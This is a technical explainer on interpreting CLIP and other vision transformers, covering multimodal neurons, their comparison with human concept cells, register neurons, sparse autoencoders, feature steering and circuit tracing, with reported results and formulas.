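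For a neuron that responds to Africa, the strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and other national symbols, while medium activations seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people pictured. Medium activations are much more common, so a label based on the top images would misdescribe what the neuron usually responds to.

### Photographs, drawings and written names

Neuron 244 in RN50x4 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, real spiders, and an image of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal. For comparison, they show a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. CLIP's neurons respond so strongly to written words that a handwritten label can change the model's classification, which is known as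 a typographic attack.

The researchers sorted many neurons into families:

- **Region neurons** respond to place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and the faces of a region's most common ethnicity. Many also respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. They make up roughly 4% of the layer, or up to 8% under a looser definition.
- **Emotion neurons** respond to facial expressions, body language and words. The happiness neuron responds to smiles and to the word "joy", and the surprise neuron responds even when most of the face is hidden.
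- **Counting neurons** respond to repeated copies of the same person or thing and distinguish how many there are.

In a sample of 50 neurons, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. They classed 18% as polysemantic and could not interpret the remaining 6%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that other people would have judged the same neurons differently. The later disagreement over how many attention heads are interpretable suggests that this could matter a lot.

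The study also contains an early account of how neurons affect the similarity score. If one ignores where things are in the image, the score is approximately

$$\frac{\mathbf{a}^{\top} M\,\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ lists the activations of the last convolutional layer, $\mathbf{y}$ is the caption's embedding and $M$ is a fixed matrix. For a given caption, $M\mathbf{y}$ contains one weight per neuron. With captions such as "I feel bored", the researchers found that CLIP represents many emotions as combinations of a few neurons. "Bored" is relaxed plus grumpy, for example, and "jealous" is success plus grumpy.

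The researchers had to clean up these lists by hand, so the equations look neater than the raw weights. As a check, they showed the model a blank image and raised the activation of the top neuron for an emotion, and the score for that emotion word increased.

### The comparison with concept cells

In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported in *Nature* that some neurons in the human brain respond to one particular person. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in costume, as well as to drawings of her and her written name. Such neurons are now called concept cells. Researchers can record them in epilepsy patients who have electrodes implanted before surgery.

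Goh and colleagues present CLIP's multimodal neurons as an artificial counterpart to these human neurons. The likeness goes beyond the Spider-Man example, since both kinds of neuron also respond to associated things. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. Goh and colleagues found no Aniston neuron in CLIP, but they found a *Friends* neuron that responds to Aniston.

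The comparison is weaker in that human concept cells can respond to several senses, while CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels. Its "multimodal" neurons respond to pictures of text. In humans, *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of a neuron that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes one that responded to the picture and smell of a banana and to the written word.

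The responses of human concept neurons also depend on the task. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings of 61 concept neurons made while patients compared pictures. Of these, 33 responded to pictures of other things only when the patient had to compare them with the neuron's preferred concept. A neuron in CLIP's image encoder has the same activation for a given image regardless of the caption, because the encoder never receives the caption.

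*Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes how human neurons can quickly form new associations from personal experience, such as meeting two people at the same event. CLIP's associations instead come from web captions and stay fixed once training ends.

Neuroscientists also disagree about what the human cells respond to. Some recent work suggests that certain responses reflect visual similarity rather than a shared concept. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject this because the study used only one trial per picture and a weak criterion for a response, though Quian Quiroga led the original discovery and so has a stake in the matter. Even neurons that respond to only one picture do not usually respond to its subject in other forms. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, only 86 of 314 such neurons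 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. CLIP and the brain are therefore alike in what some of their neurons respond to, but this is not evidence that they compute those responses in the same way.

### Associations that could cause harm

By looking at individual neurons, researchers also found stereotypes they might not have thought to test for. OpenAI reported that neuron 1895, which responds to the Middle East, is associated with terrorism, and that neuron 395, which responds to immigration, also responds to Latin America. Neuron 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

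Goh and colleagues checked the first association without relying on a single neuron. They rendered words as images, fed them to the image encoder, and subtracted the average activation for 10,000 English words. The resulting vector for "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the one for "Muslims", the highest value for any word that doesn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because all the images show black text on a white background.

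A neuron for a sensitive topic does not by itself make a model's output biased. One neuron in CLIP responds to hate speech and sexual content, and Goh and colleagues suggest that it might help the model match hateful images with captions that refute them. The caption weights are more worrying, because they concern which neurons raise the similarity score between an image and a caption. A neuron for Asian culture contributes to "I feel pressured", and one for overweight people contributes to "I feel confident". Finding out how often these weights change a prediction would require tests on real photographs.

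### No neuron for San Francisco

Searching through neurons did not reveal everything that the model can recognise. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell whether one of their personal photos was taken in San Francisco, and could sometimes identify the neighbourhood. But they found no San Francisco neuron, and the city did not seem to break down into neurons for simpler concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the model represents the city as a direction across many neurons or as something more complex.

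The evidence that CLIP recognises personal photos is only anecdotal, though the original CLIP paper also reports precise geolocation. Most of the people that CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own and correspond to combinations of neurons. Failing to find a neuron for something is therefore very weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

### From a neuron through the attention heads to the output

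The additive structure of vision transformers makes it possible to calculate a neuron's direct effect on the embedding exactly. Neuron $n$ in layer $l$ adds an output vector $w^{l,n}$, scaled by the neuron's activation, to each token. The direct effect depends only on the activation on the class token. It is small and nearly constant across images, which is consistent with the results of mean-ablating the MLPs.

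Removing the neuron from the running model is not very informative either. Many neurons encode the same concept, and later layers can compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore follow the path in between, from a neuron through the later attention heads and then directly to the output:

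$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\;p_i^{l,n}(I)\Big)\, P\,W^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

The sums run over every later layer $l'$, its heads $h$ and all tokens $i$. Here $p_i^{l,n}(I)$ is the neuron's activation on token $i$, and $\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)$ is the class token's attention to that token in a later head. These two numbers depend on the image, while the vector $P\,W^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$ is fixed for each combination of neuron and head (apart from layer normalisation, which the researchers handle much as they did for attention heads).

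Suppose a neuron has activations of 3 and 1 on two patches, and a later head gives these patches attention weights of 0.2 and 0.1. Through this head, the neuron adds 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7 times the head's fixed vector to the embedding. Another head has its own fixed vector and may give the patches different weights.

The formula leaves out several ways a neuron can affect the embedding, such as changing which tokens later heads attend to and activating or suppressing later neurons.

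### What the second-order effects show

Gandelsman and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. Mean-ablating the second-order effects lowered ImageNet accuracy most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. For layer 9, accuracy fell to 29.6%. It fell only to 52.3% when they replaced the activations in the running model instead, a difference they attribute to self-repair. The 29.6% figure reflects how much class information travels along the second-order path, while 52.3% is closer to the accuracy the model would have without the neurons. In a ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and the effect was spread over more layers.

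Each neuron matters for only a small share of images. Mean-ablating a neuron's second-order effect on all but the 2% of images where that effect is largest does not significantly change accuracy.

The sum over heads can in principle point in many directions, because each head has a different fixed vector. In practice one direction does most of the work. For each neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues took the images with the largest effects, computed the first principal component $r_n^l$ of those effects, and replaced every effect with

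$$\phi_n^l(I) \approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l + b_n^l$$

where $x_n^l(I)$ is a number that depends on the image and $b_n^l$ is the average effect. Accuracy barely changed, although the first component explained only 48.2% of the variance in layer 9. The rest evidently matters little for telling ImageNet classes apart, but it could matter for other tasks. For indirect effects, the first component explained only 11.0%.

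Because $r_n^l$ lies in the shared embedding space, it can be approximated by a weighted sum of text embeddings:

$$r_n^l \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m}\gamma_j\, g(t_j)$$

Here $g$ is again the text encoder. Orthogonal matching pursuit, the signal-processing method that TextSpan resembles, picks the texts $t_j$ from a pool of either common English words or ChatGPT-written image descriptions. Neuron 4 in layer 9 has "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent" among its top words, and its strongest images show matching objects. Some weights are negative, such as neuron 391's weight for "swelling", while its weight for "woodworking" is positive.

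A few words give a readable label for a neuron but miss much of its direction. The model approaches its original accuracy only when 128 texts describe each neuron, which is too many to read as a label. With short lists, full descriptions worked better than single words, but the difference vanished as the lists grew.

Gandelsman and colleagues also used the directions to locate objects. For each class name, they chose the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest absolute dot products with the name's embedding, and averaged their activations on each patch. On ImageNet-segmentation, the resulting maps classified 78.1% of pixels correctly, with a mean intersection over union of 59.0%. The researchers' earlier method, based on attention heads, reached 76.5% and 58.1%, and raw attention maps reached 69.6% and 49.8%.

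The gain over the head-based method is small. The neuron maps covered more of each object, while the head maps highlighted its distinctive parts. The neuron maps also leave out the attention weights $\alpha_i^{l',h}$, so they can highlight a patch where relevant neurons are active even if the later heads copy nothing from it.

### Neurons that create outlier tokens

Some neurons have a function that no caption could describe. In 2024, Darcet and colleagues reported that vision transformers turn a few patch tokens into outliers with very long vectors, mostly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds. The class token attends strongly to these outliers, which creates bright spots in attention maps where the image shows nothing of interest. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) reproduced the finding in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. The outlier tokens contained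 little information about their own patch but a lot about the whole image.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to a small set of neurons. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons have consistently high activations on them. In DINOv2's ViT-L/14, they appear after layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons. The researchers call these register neurons and find them by averaging each neuron's activation over all outlier positions.

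To test whether register neurons cause the outliers, Jiang and colleagues copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activations on all other tokens to zero. The outlier and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. Random neurons had no such effect, even with the same high activations. This is strong evidence that register neurons cause the outliers, because the experiment controls where the outlier appears and rules out high activation alone as the explanation.

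The model's accuracy depends on these tokens. Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere lowered the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 by about 20%. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a token that belongs to no patch, which they call a test-time register, and moved the register neurons' activations there. Accuracy stayed at 71.3% for ViT-B/16 and 76.4% for ViT-L/14, without retraining. Darcet and colleagues had instead trained models from scratch with extra tokens.

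The table shows how this affected heatmaps made from the class token's average attention in the last layer, measured on ImageNet-segmentation. Average precision evaluates the heatmaps without a fixed threshold.

| Model | Mean intersection over union | Pixel accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 34.7% | 76.0% | 79.2% |
| OpenCLIP, test-time register | 40.0% | 74.2% | 82.1% |
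| DINOv2 | 38.3% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| DINOv2, test-time register | 38.9% | 87.6% | 81.1% |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 33.9% | 91.4% | 79.0% |

OpenCLIP's maps improved on two measures and got slightly worse on the third, while DINOv2's hardly changed. A test of object discovery, which locates objects without labels, showed the opposite pattern. On the VOC 2007 dataset, the share of correctly located objects rose from 32.2% to 53.8% for DINOv2 but only from 30.8% to 30.9% for OpenCLIP. Darcet and colleagues suggested that OpenCLIP gained little because its attention heads may copy very little from the outlier tokens even though they attend to them. If so, outliers should distort heatmaps of what the heads copy less than they distort heatmaps of attention weights. Either way, a bright spot in an attention map is poor evidence that the patch below it affected the embedding.

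Register neurons create a token that stores information about the whole image. Their strongest activations fall on patches of sky or wall, so a researcher relying on dataset examples might mislabel them "plain background".

### Several concepts in one neuron

Most neurons respond to the content of the image, but often to more than one kind. One neuron in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 has both "yacht" and "cabriolet" among its top words, and its top images show boats and cars. When Gandelsman and colleagues looked at the top 50 images instead of the top 10, they found more concepts that the top four texts did not cover.

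Goh and colleagues noticed that the concepts a CLIP neuron responds to often have a superficial link. For example, one neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. They suggest that such neurons may have formed early in training, when the model could not yet distinguish the similar words, but they do not rule out coincidence.

These overlaps can cause errors. Gandelsman and colleagues selected neurons that favour one class over another, collected words from their text descriptions, and used a language model and an image generator to produce pictures of the correct class together with things those words describe. CLIP misclassified an average of 22.7 out of 100 dog pictures as deer. The average was 0.3 with words from random neurons and 3.3 with words chosen only for their similarity to the class names. For the other four pairs of classes, 5.3% to 8.0% of the pictures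 caused the intended error, and for birds misclassified as frogs, the advantage over similar words was within the spread between runs. The text descriptions therefore capture some real confusions, though most of the pictures did not cause the intended error.

Splitting neurons into smaller parts makes them only somewhat easier to interpret. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, by Bu and Gandelsman, separates each neuron's contribution in RN50x16 by the attention head that carries it. Reducing every neuron to one direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%. Reducing every pair of neuron and head to one direction did not lower accuracy, but this follows from the algebra, since a pair always contributes a multiple of one fixed vector. The images that the pairs respond to are more informative. For example, a neuron for butterflies has a pair that responds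 most to clothing with butterflies on it. But many pairs still respond to unrelated things.

Goh and colleagues found individual neurons easier to interpret than random directions, which is a reason to use neurons as the unit of analysis. But neurons still match concepts poorly, because one neuron can respond to several concepts, and a concept such as San Francisco can be spread over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders instead learn new directions from the activations of a whole layer.

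## Sparse autoencoders: finding, testing and chaining learned features

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if several concepts share the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each concept is then a direction across many neurons, as OpenAI's researchers suspected for San Francisco. This works if only a few of the concepts appear in any one image. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover these directions by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set.

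### Encoder, decoder and loss

In its basic form, an SAE turns an activation $x$ into feature activations $z$ and then turns these back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ computes one number per feature, and the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is the feature's activation. The bias $b$ shifts the origin. Training needs no labels, because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input. The penalty with weight $\lambda$ pushes most feature activations to zero, which makes the code sparse.

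As a side effect, the penalty makes feature activations too small. Suppose an activation is (3, 2, 0.5) and three features, for dogs, grass and leads, point along the three axes. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest at feature activations of 2.5, 1.5 and 0, because the penalty lowers each one by half a unit. The squared error is 0.75, or 5.7% of the vector's squared length of 13.25. This ratio is called the fraction of variance unexplained.

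The TopK variant drops this penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest activations, setting the rest to zero. In the example, $k=2$ leaves 3 and 2 unchanged, and the unexplained fraction falls to 1.9%. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses TopK for CLIP and two other vision transformers. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) uses BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations in a batch of $n$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a plain one.

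All these versions lose the lead in the example. If the model uses it to tell a pet from a stray, an explanation based on the features will miss this, even though the reconstruction is 98% accurate. The error term $x-\hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it can be important even when it is small.

Training can also leave many features inactive on every input. To revive these dead features, both studies use them to reconstruct the error $x-\hat{x}$ and add the remaining difference to the loss.

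Matryoshka SAEs address the choice of $k$, or of the number of features. With few features, the SAE has to learn broad concepts, and with many it tends to split them into narrow ones. A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs the activation several times, with more and more features, and adds up the errors:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\lVert x-\hat{x}^{(j)}\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th reconstruction and $\alpha_j$ its weight. Some versions enlarge the part of the dictionary that the SAE may use, while Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, increase $k$. Their reconstructions of CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals and explained over 90% of the variance, with about 80% of the features inactive. In a dictionary of 6,000 features, that sparsity would still leave about 1,200 active on each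 image, too many for anyone to read. The researchers extracted over 120 named concepts and used them to search for similar images and to look for bias in classifiers of celebrity portraits.

### Where to attach the autoencoder

An SAE can work on the final image embedding, on the class token in some layer, or on the patch tokens. An SAE on the final embedding gives one list of features for the whole image, and their directions lie in the shared space, where they can be compared with text. An SAE on the patch tokens gives one list per patch, so a feature's activations form a map of the image. The directions of these patch features lie in the residual stream, outside the shared space, so comparing them with text requires the same caution as for other intermediate vectors.

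In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, SAEs in deeper layers, except the last two, generally needed more features or a higher $k$ to reach the same error. The features also changed from colours and lines in early layers to objects in later ones.

Even in a single layer, patch features differ in how much of the image they depend on. A feature labelled "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to a patch of fur. Ro and colleagues measure this by moving the image slightly:

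1. Find the five images that activate the feature most.
2. Cut two crops from each image, one shifted by a single patch horizontally and vertically, so that most patches appear in both.
3. Compare the feature's activation maps on the shared patches using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that activation would have to travel to turn one map into the other.
4. Divide by the diagonal of the shared area and average over the five images.

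In ViT-B/16, the shared area is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4. A feature whose activation moved three patches would score 3/18.4 = 0.16. The researchers set a threshold of 0.14, based on a gap in the distribution of scores, and call features above it global and the others local. In this model, 17,329 features counted as local and 7,247 as global.

The global features are closely related to the outlier tokens that register neurons create. In ViT-B/16, the features' average activation was 83.5 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on other tokens. The location of outliers is unstable under the one-patch shift, which explains why these features score so high.

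Ro and colleagues then removed each group by subtracting its part of the reconstruction from the final patch tokens. They trained new linear probes on the modified tokens for ImageNet classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and depth estimation.

| CLIP model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (mean IoU) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 74.8% | 25.9% | 0.884 |
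| ViT-B/16 | Global | 75.5% | 26.0% | 0.862 |
| ViT-B/16 | Local | 64.9% | 11.7% | 0.948 |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 80.8% | 26.7% | 0.803 |
| ViT-L/14 | Global | 81.3% | 26.4% | 0.799 |
| ViT-L/14 | Local | 78.3% | 13.9% | 0.888 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | None | 80.7% | 24.9% | 0.806 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Global | 82.1% | 24.0% | 0.789 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Local | 82.9% | 15.5% | 0.883 |

Removing local features roughly halved segmentation quality in the two smaller settings and clearly reduced it in the third, so these features carry most of the information about individual patches. The classification results are less consistent, and removing either group improved accuracy in the 336-pixel model. Because the probes were new, the experiment measures which information a linear classifier can still access, and CLIP itself may use the features differently. The local group in ViT-B/16 is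 also more than twice as large as the other group, so some of the damage may come from removing more features.

### How features get their names

The directions an SAE learns are numbered but not labelled, so researchers have to work out what each one represents. They usually look at the images that activate a feature most, but the strongest activations may not be typical, as with Goh and colleagues' Africa neuron.

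In early layers, the top images can be useless because a feature may be active on a single patch, and a viewer who sees only the whole photograph can't tell which corner or edge caused the response. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore shows the most active patches next to the images. With the patches visible, many early features that had seemed meaningless turned out to detect simple patterns such as L-shaped corners.

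Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a statistical objection to any cut-off. If a feature is rarely active, most of the images above a threshold lie just above it, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples and suggest a different label. They propose to weight natural images smoothly instead. An image $x$ with natural probability $p(x)$ and feature activation $s(x)$ gets a weight proportional to

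$$p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours stronger activations. They draw examples from this distribution with an image generator. In a two-dimensional toy model, a small change in the target activation altered the cut-off distribution by 0.035, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event, and the smooth one by 0.019. The method's tests on a real network used DINOv3, an image encoder trained without captions, so how much the choice of threshold distorts labels for CLIP features is still unknown. Generated examples also depend on what the generator can draw.

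The shared space makes it possible to name features without looking at images. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, train an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings and give each feature the word whose text embedding is closest to its decoder direction $w_i$:

$$\mathrm{name}(i) = \arg\max_{t}\;\cos\big(w_i,\,g(t)\big)$$

Here $t$ runs over a vocabulary and $g$ is the text encoder. The names then serve as the concepts of a concept bottleneck, a classifier that decides only from scores for named concepts. The formula names every feature, even when the vocabulary has no suitable word, and the modality gap keeps even good matches from lying close together. Each name is a hypothesis to check against the images that activate the feature.

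### Does a feature have one meaning?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares how interpretable features and neurons are. The researchers mixed 640 examples of the two per layer and, without knowing which were features, rated whether each was interpretable with "yes", "maybe" or "no". Sixteen students without experience in the field did the same. Both groups found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where some features stood for things such as the narrow space between two objects. The researchers also annotated 6,600 features by hand across the three models.

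Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) replaced the raters with a formula in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Their monosemanticity score asks whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other:

$$\mathrm{MS}_i = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image encoder. Suppose two images with a similarity of 0.8 each have an activation of 1, and a third image, with a similarity of 0.2 to both, has an activation of 0.2. The three pairs have weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the score is (0.8 + 0.04 + 0.04)/1.4 = 0.63.

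SAE features scored clearly higher than neurons, and dictionary size and sparsity made the most difference. *Sparse CLIP* uses a related measure called Clarity, which gives equal weight to every pair of images above a very low activation threshold. The example above would have a Clarity of only 0.4, because the weak response counts as much as the strong ones. The two measures can therefore disagree about whether a feature is clean or mixed.

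Both measures use visual similarity as a sign that a feature has a single meaning. A feature for the colour red may respond to a fire engine, a rose and a jumper, which have dissimilar embeddings in a general-purpose encoder. It will score low even though a person could name it at once. A feature that responds to a texture can also score high if the photographs sharing that texture are otherwise similar.

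### From activation to use

A feature that is active on images of dogs need not affect how the model classifies dogs. The SAE's loss rewards an accurate reconstruction, and a direction can help with that even if later layers ignore it. Steering tests the connection directly. To change feature $i$ from $z_i$ to a chosen value $z_i'$ in the running model, one adds the difference along its direction:

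$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\,w_i$$

This formula also leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Replacing $x$ with the changed reconstruction would remove whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the result would combine the effect of that loss with the effect of the feature.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) applied the test to CLIP in *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured how specifically the output changed when they raised a feature or a neuron, and found that only 10–15% of each could be steered. Since the shares are similar, the SAE helps mostly because it is larger, which gives it thousands more steerable directions than the neurons provide. The other 85–90% include features that looked interpretable from their images. Some of them may still matter in combination, or affect later features without changing the output much on their own.

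The same researchers suppressed selected features to separate properties that the model confuses. This improved results on Waterbirds, on celebrity portraits and against typographic attacks. Separation was best in the middle layers.

Steering a CLIP encoder can also change what a language model writes. Pach and colleagues attached an SAE to the CLIP encoder of LLaVA, a system that passes image tokens to a language model. Raising a feature's activation on those tokens moved LLaVA's text towards the feature's concept, without any change to the language model's weights. This is good evidence that the language model responds to the feature's direction, but weaker evidence about normal use, because the intervention can push activations well beyond the values that occur with real photographs.

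### Using features to guide fine-tuning

Fine-tuning CLIP on a particular dataset usually improves its accuracy on that dataset but reduces it on unusual images. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, used an SAE to examine and then limit this drop in accuracy. They trained a TopK SAE on the image embeddings of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and kept it fixed while fine-tuning the image encoder.

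After ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, the SAE left 128% of the variance unexplained, so its reconstruction was worse than a vector of zeros. Only 19% of the original features were still active on the same images. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model lost about 80% of its concepts, but the SAE's fit is too poor to distinguish a concept that has disappeared from one that now has a different direction.

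Their method, SAE-FT, adds two penalties to the usual classification loss. Write $\Delta r$ for the change in an image's embedding since the start of fine-tuning and $\Delta s$ for the change in its feature activations. The first penalty,

$$\lVert \Delta r - W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Delta s\rVert^2,$$

is small only if the features account for the whole change. The other penalises activation in features that were inactive on the same image in the original model. Since a TopK SAE always has $k$ active features, this encourages the model to reweight the features it already used.

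For example, the original model classified a picture of a pirate ship as a schooner, and its schooner feature was more active than its pirate-ship feature. After SAE-FT, the pirate-ship feature was more active and the model classified the picture correctly, though the schooner feature stayed active.

The next table compares several fine-tuning methods. The L2 penalty, the simplest alternative, only keeps $\lVert\Delta r\rVert^2$ small. "Shifted images" is the average over four datasets of drawings, difficult photographs and newly collected images.

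| Method | ImageNet | Shifted images | Features kept | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 59.5% | 100% | 22% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 19% | 128% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 67% | 23% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 78% | 25% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from keeping the embedding close to the original, which the L2 penalty does without using any features. Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's advantage over the L2 penalty marginal. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, SAE-FT reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 38.1, against 34.7 for the L2 penalty. This difference is more convincing because the standard deviation over three runs was 1.6, but it comes from one dataset. The SAE's more reliable benefit is a record of which features became stronger or weaker during training.

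### Training a sparse model from the start

An SAE is trained on the activations of a finished model, and its reconstruction of them loses some information. *Sparse CLIP* avoids the reconstruction step by making the embeddings sparse during contrastive training. The final projection of each encoder produces many more numbers than in standard CLIP, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero.

The way the similarity score is calculated suggests why this produces sparsity. If no coordinate is negative, the dot product of two embeddings can't be negative either, and it is zero only when they share no active coordinates. Training to separate mismatched pictures and captions therefore pushes their embeddings to use different coordinates. The paper relies on the more formal result that contrastive learning with non-negative embeddings is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation.

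In small experiments with 15 million image-caption pairs, the ReLU alone lowered accuracy and extra dimensions helped only with the ReLU in place, so both changes were needed. Adding an explicit sparsity penalty or a TopK step worked worse, apparently because it made the embeddings sparse before the model had learned much. The cap on the temperature parameter $t$ also controlled sparsity, for reasons the researchers can't fully explain.

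They then trained a ViT-L/14 on 2.2 billion pairs with 55,296 dimensions instead of 768. A second version, Sparse+, uses a lower cap. The table compares these models with a dense model trained the same way. It also compares an SAE from the Prisma toolkit with the OpenAI model it was added to. The fourth column averages scores on ImageNet and five variants, and the last averages scores on six datasets that test fine distinctions, such as those between types of flowers or aircraft.

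| Model | Active | ImageNet | ImageNet and variants | Fine distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ViT-L/14 | 100% | 78.0% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| Sparse | 0.66% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 81.0% |
| Sparse+ | 0.47% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI model | 100% | 68.8% | 57.5% | 71.1% |
| The same with an SAE | 2.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% | 69.5% |

The sparse model gained half a point on the average over ImageNet and its variants, while the SAE lost 0.9 points. The gap is much smaller on ImageNet itself, where the sparse model lost 0.9 points and the SAE lost 1.3. The two models also differ in backbone and training data. The paper lists the OpenAI model as a ViT-B/32, which is probably a mistake, because its 68.8% exceeds the 68.3% that Morelli and colleagues give for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, a model with smaller patches. The larger projection also increases the image encoder's parameter count by 14%, which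 may account for some of the sparse model's accuracy.

Sparsity hurts retrieval more clearly. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with captions, the share of captions whose correct image ranked first fell from 45.5% to 43.7%, and to 41.8% for Sparse+. The researchers suspect that the sparse models focus on the main subject, while COCO captions often mention several things.

Random ImageNet images score 0.485 on Clarity, the Prisma SAE 0.519 and Sparse+ 0.559. About 86% of Sparse+ features were active on some ImageNet images, compared with 45% of the SAE's. Most features respond to both images and text, so a feature can be named after a word that activates it. The researchers ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and found features for "dog", for British things such as currency and buildings, and for David Beckham.

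A feature's meaning can change during training. The Beckham feature first responded to goatees and then to the actor Ryan Gosling. A label therefore applies to only one checkpoint, and the feature with the same number in an earlier checkpoint may mean something else.

To test steering, the researchers connected Sparse+ to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and asked the combined system to name the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet images. For each image, they set the top features of the correct label to zero and raised those of a randomly chosen label. The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one. Changing one or two features with a strength of 2 worked best. When more features were changed at high strengths, the system increasingly produced abnormally long answers.

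All these results concern newly trained models. They show that a contrastive model can be both accurate and sparse, but the features of Sparse CLIP do not explain the CLIP or SigLIP checkpoints that people already use.

### Following a tennis ball through CLIP

Most SAE studies examine one layer at a time, so they don't show how a late-layer feature for "tennis ball" forms from earlier features for edges and colours. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* connects the features of neighbouring layers into a circuit, a small graph of features that together produce an output.

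The method puts an SAE on the residual stream after each layer and averages every feature over all tokens. It then estimates how much feature $u$ in one layer affects the score $m$ of a class by way of feature $d$ in the next:

$$I(u\to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u')$$

Here $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. If $u$ is 2 units above its median, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises the class score by 0.3, the connection has a strength of 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3. The method starts at the last layer and selects the features with the largest effect on the class. It then selects the features in the layer below with the strongest connections to those, and continues down to the first layer. Each SAE's reconstruction error gets its own node, so the graph also shows where information passes through this unlabeled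 error.

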